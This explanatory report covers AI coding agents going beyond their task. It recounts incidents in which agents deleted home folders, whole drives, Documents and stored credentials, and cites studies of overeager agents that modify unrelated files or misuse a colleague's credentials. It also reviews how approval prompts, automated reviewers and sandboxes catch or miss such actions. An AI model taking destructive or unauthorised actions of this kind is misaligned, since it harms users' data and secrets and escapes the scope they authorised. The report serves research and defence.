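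In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run a recursive delete from the top of his filesystem. According to Adversa AI, a security company, the system blocked the deletion of protected folders such as `/bin`, but he lost every file his account owned. He had not turned off the permission prompts.

A month later, a user asked Google's Antigravity coding tool to clear a project's cache, and it wiped his entire D: drive, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. The tool was in a mode that runs commands without asking the user first. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) identifies him as a photographer, not a developer. A press report in the AI Incident Database adds that he couldn't recover the files but had backed up most of them on another drive.

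Quoting mistakes can also be harmful. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident* describes a GitHub report from November 2025 in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~`. When it tried to delete the folder, it didn't quote the name, so the shell expanded `~` to the user's home folder.

In spring 2026, a Windows user of the Cursor editor reported in *Critical incident*, a post on the company's forum, that an agent had left the open repository and deleted the Documents folder and the credentials stored in Windows. A reply called this a known issue. Cursor's protection for files outside the repository covered only its editing tools, and on Windows a terminal command could act anywhere on the disk that the user could. This incident is an example of the second row of the table.

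OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux acknowledged a similar fault in July 2026, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports of its GPT-5.6 model deleting files. In the most common case, the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox. The model tried to change the variable that holds the home folder's location to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. The evaluation group METR reported in August that agents OpenAI was testing had reached an outside company's systems in July.

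Most of these accounts come from the affected users and are hard for outsiders to check, but Cursor's forum reply and Sottiaux's statement make the general pattern credible. A root would not have prevented any of the damage, because the shell tools involved ran whatever command the model wrote. A sandbox limited to the project would have prevented nearly all of it.

In the broadest study, Zhong and colleagues classed 207 of 290 reports as confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and in 42% of these the harm went beyond the project. It affected system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. Where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of losses were at least partly permanent. These shares describe published complaints, and people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a stray edit. Nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

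### How often agents exceed their task

None of the main benchmarks measures how often an agent acts outside its assigned directory. They count unauthorised actions in general, many of which take place inside the project. The field is also young. In July 2026, the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* listed only one paper under this kind of measurement.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies overeager agents, which do more than the user asked on a harmless task. The team built 500 scenarios, each with at least one tempting but unauthorised action. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. They ran four agent products with several models, about 7,500 runs in all, and recorded both shell commands and file-tool calls.

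Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code, so the program around the model mattered more than the choice of model. The benefit of stopping to ask depends on how the user answers.

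The rates should be lower in ordinary work, because the scenarios contain traps. The automatic judge also overcounted. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the ones it had flagged were acceptable, all in one type of scenario.

The team also used 76 paired scenarios to test whether a written statement of scope helps. With one model, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt included a statement of what the user had authorised, and overstepped in 17.1% of runs without it. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the larger and more varied set. Stating the boundary in the prompt is worthwhile, but its effect evidently varies a lot with the task.

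Other measurements differ widely, mostly because of how researchers chose the tasks:

- *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks, using scenarios designed to provoke it.
- Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, found that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and made unnecessary changes to the system in up to 53% of system tasks. These are the worst results of any combination. In code-writing tasks, Claude Code modified unrelated files 1% of the time.
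- Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had three models continue real coding sessions, for 900 runs in all. The models' average overreach was between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven runs in ten got the lowest score. Agents misused a colleague's credentials in between 1% and 6% of the runs that offered the chance.

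The study by Lim and Neo is probably the best guide to everyday work, where serious overreach seems uncommon. But an agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, and one bad deletion can destroy years of files.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared written rules with an enforced limit by giving coding agents a page of rules and putting a filter in front of a mock service to block forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules and twice with them, and the filter blocked every attempt. That is too few attempts to tell whether the rules changed anything, and none of the boundaries tested was a folder. Like the page of rules, a root can't stop a tool whose developer ignores it.

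### How well approval prompts catch overreach

Many hosts ask the user before an agent runs a command, which lets the user stop actions that no file limit covers. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

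Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in someone else's test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own machines. Even so, the decline over a session fits other evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines more than growing trust.

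People seem to do better when the prompt is easier to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who judged each action separately blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, an automated reviewer blocked about 54%, and people who had set standing rules in advance blocked about 40%. These shares were calculated from the study's reported counts and differences. The standing rules did worse partly because participants mostly chose "ask", then approved the action when asked.

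Yan's participants read descriptions of everyday actions such as spending money or deleting something, but developers usually get a raw one-line command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies this as the least informative kind of prompt in common use. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts in 31 of their reports and automatic approval in 80.

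A workspace boundary can reduce the number of permission prompts. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review those edits through version control. Shell commands and file operations outside the project go to the automated reviewer unless an existing rule already allows them. This is a sensible use of a folder boundary because it doesn't depend on each server to enforce it. But the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions that Anthropic collected, and an agent can do a lot of damage inside the project. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

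Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that moves most of the user's review to the end of the session. It holds back every change until the user accepts it. When a program tries to open a sensitive file, YoloFS asks the user for permission and shows the path instead of the command. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less. YoloFS can't recall a ticket the agent has already posted, so the user still has to control what the agent can send.
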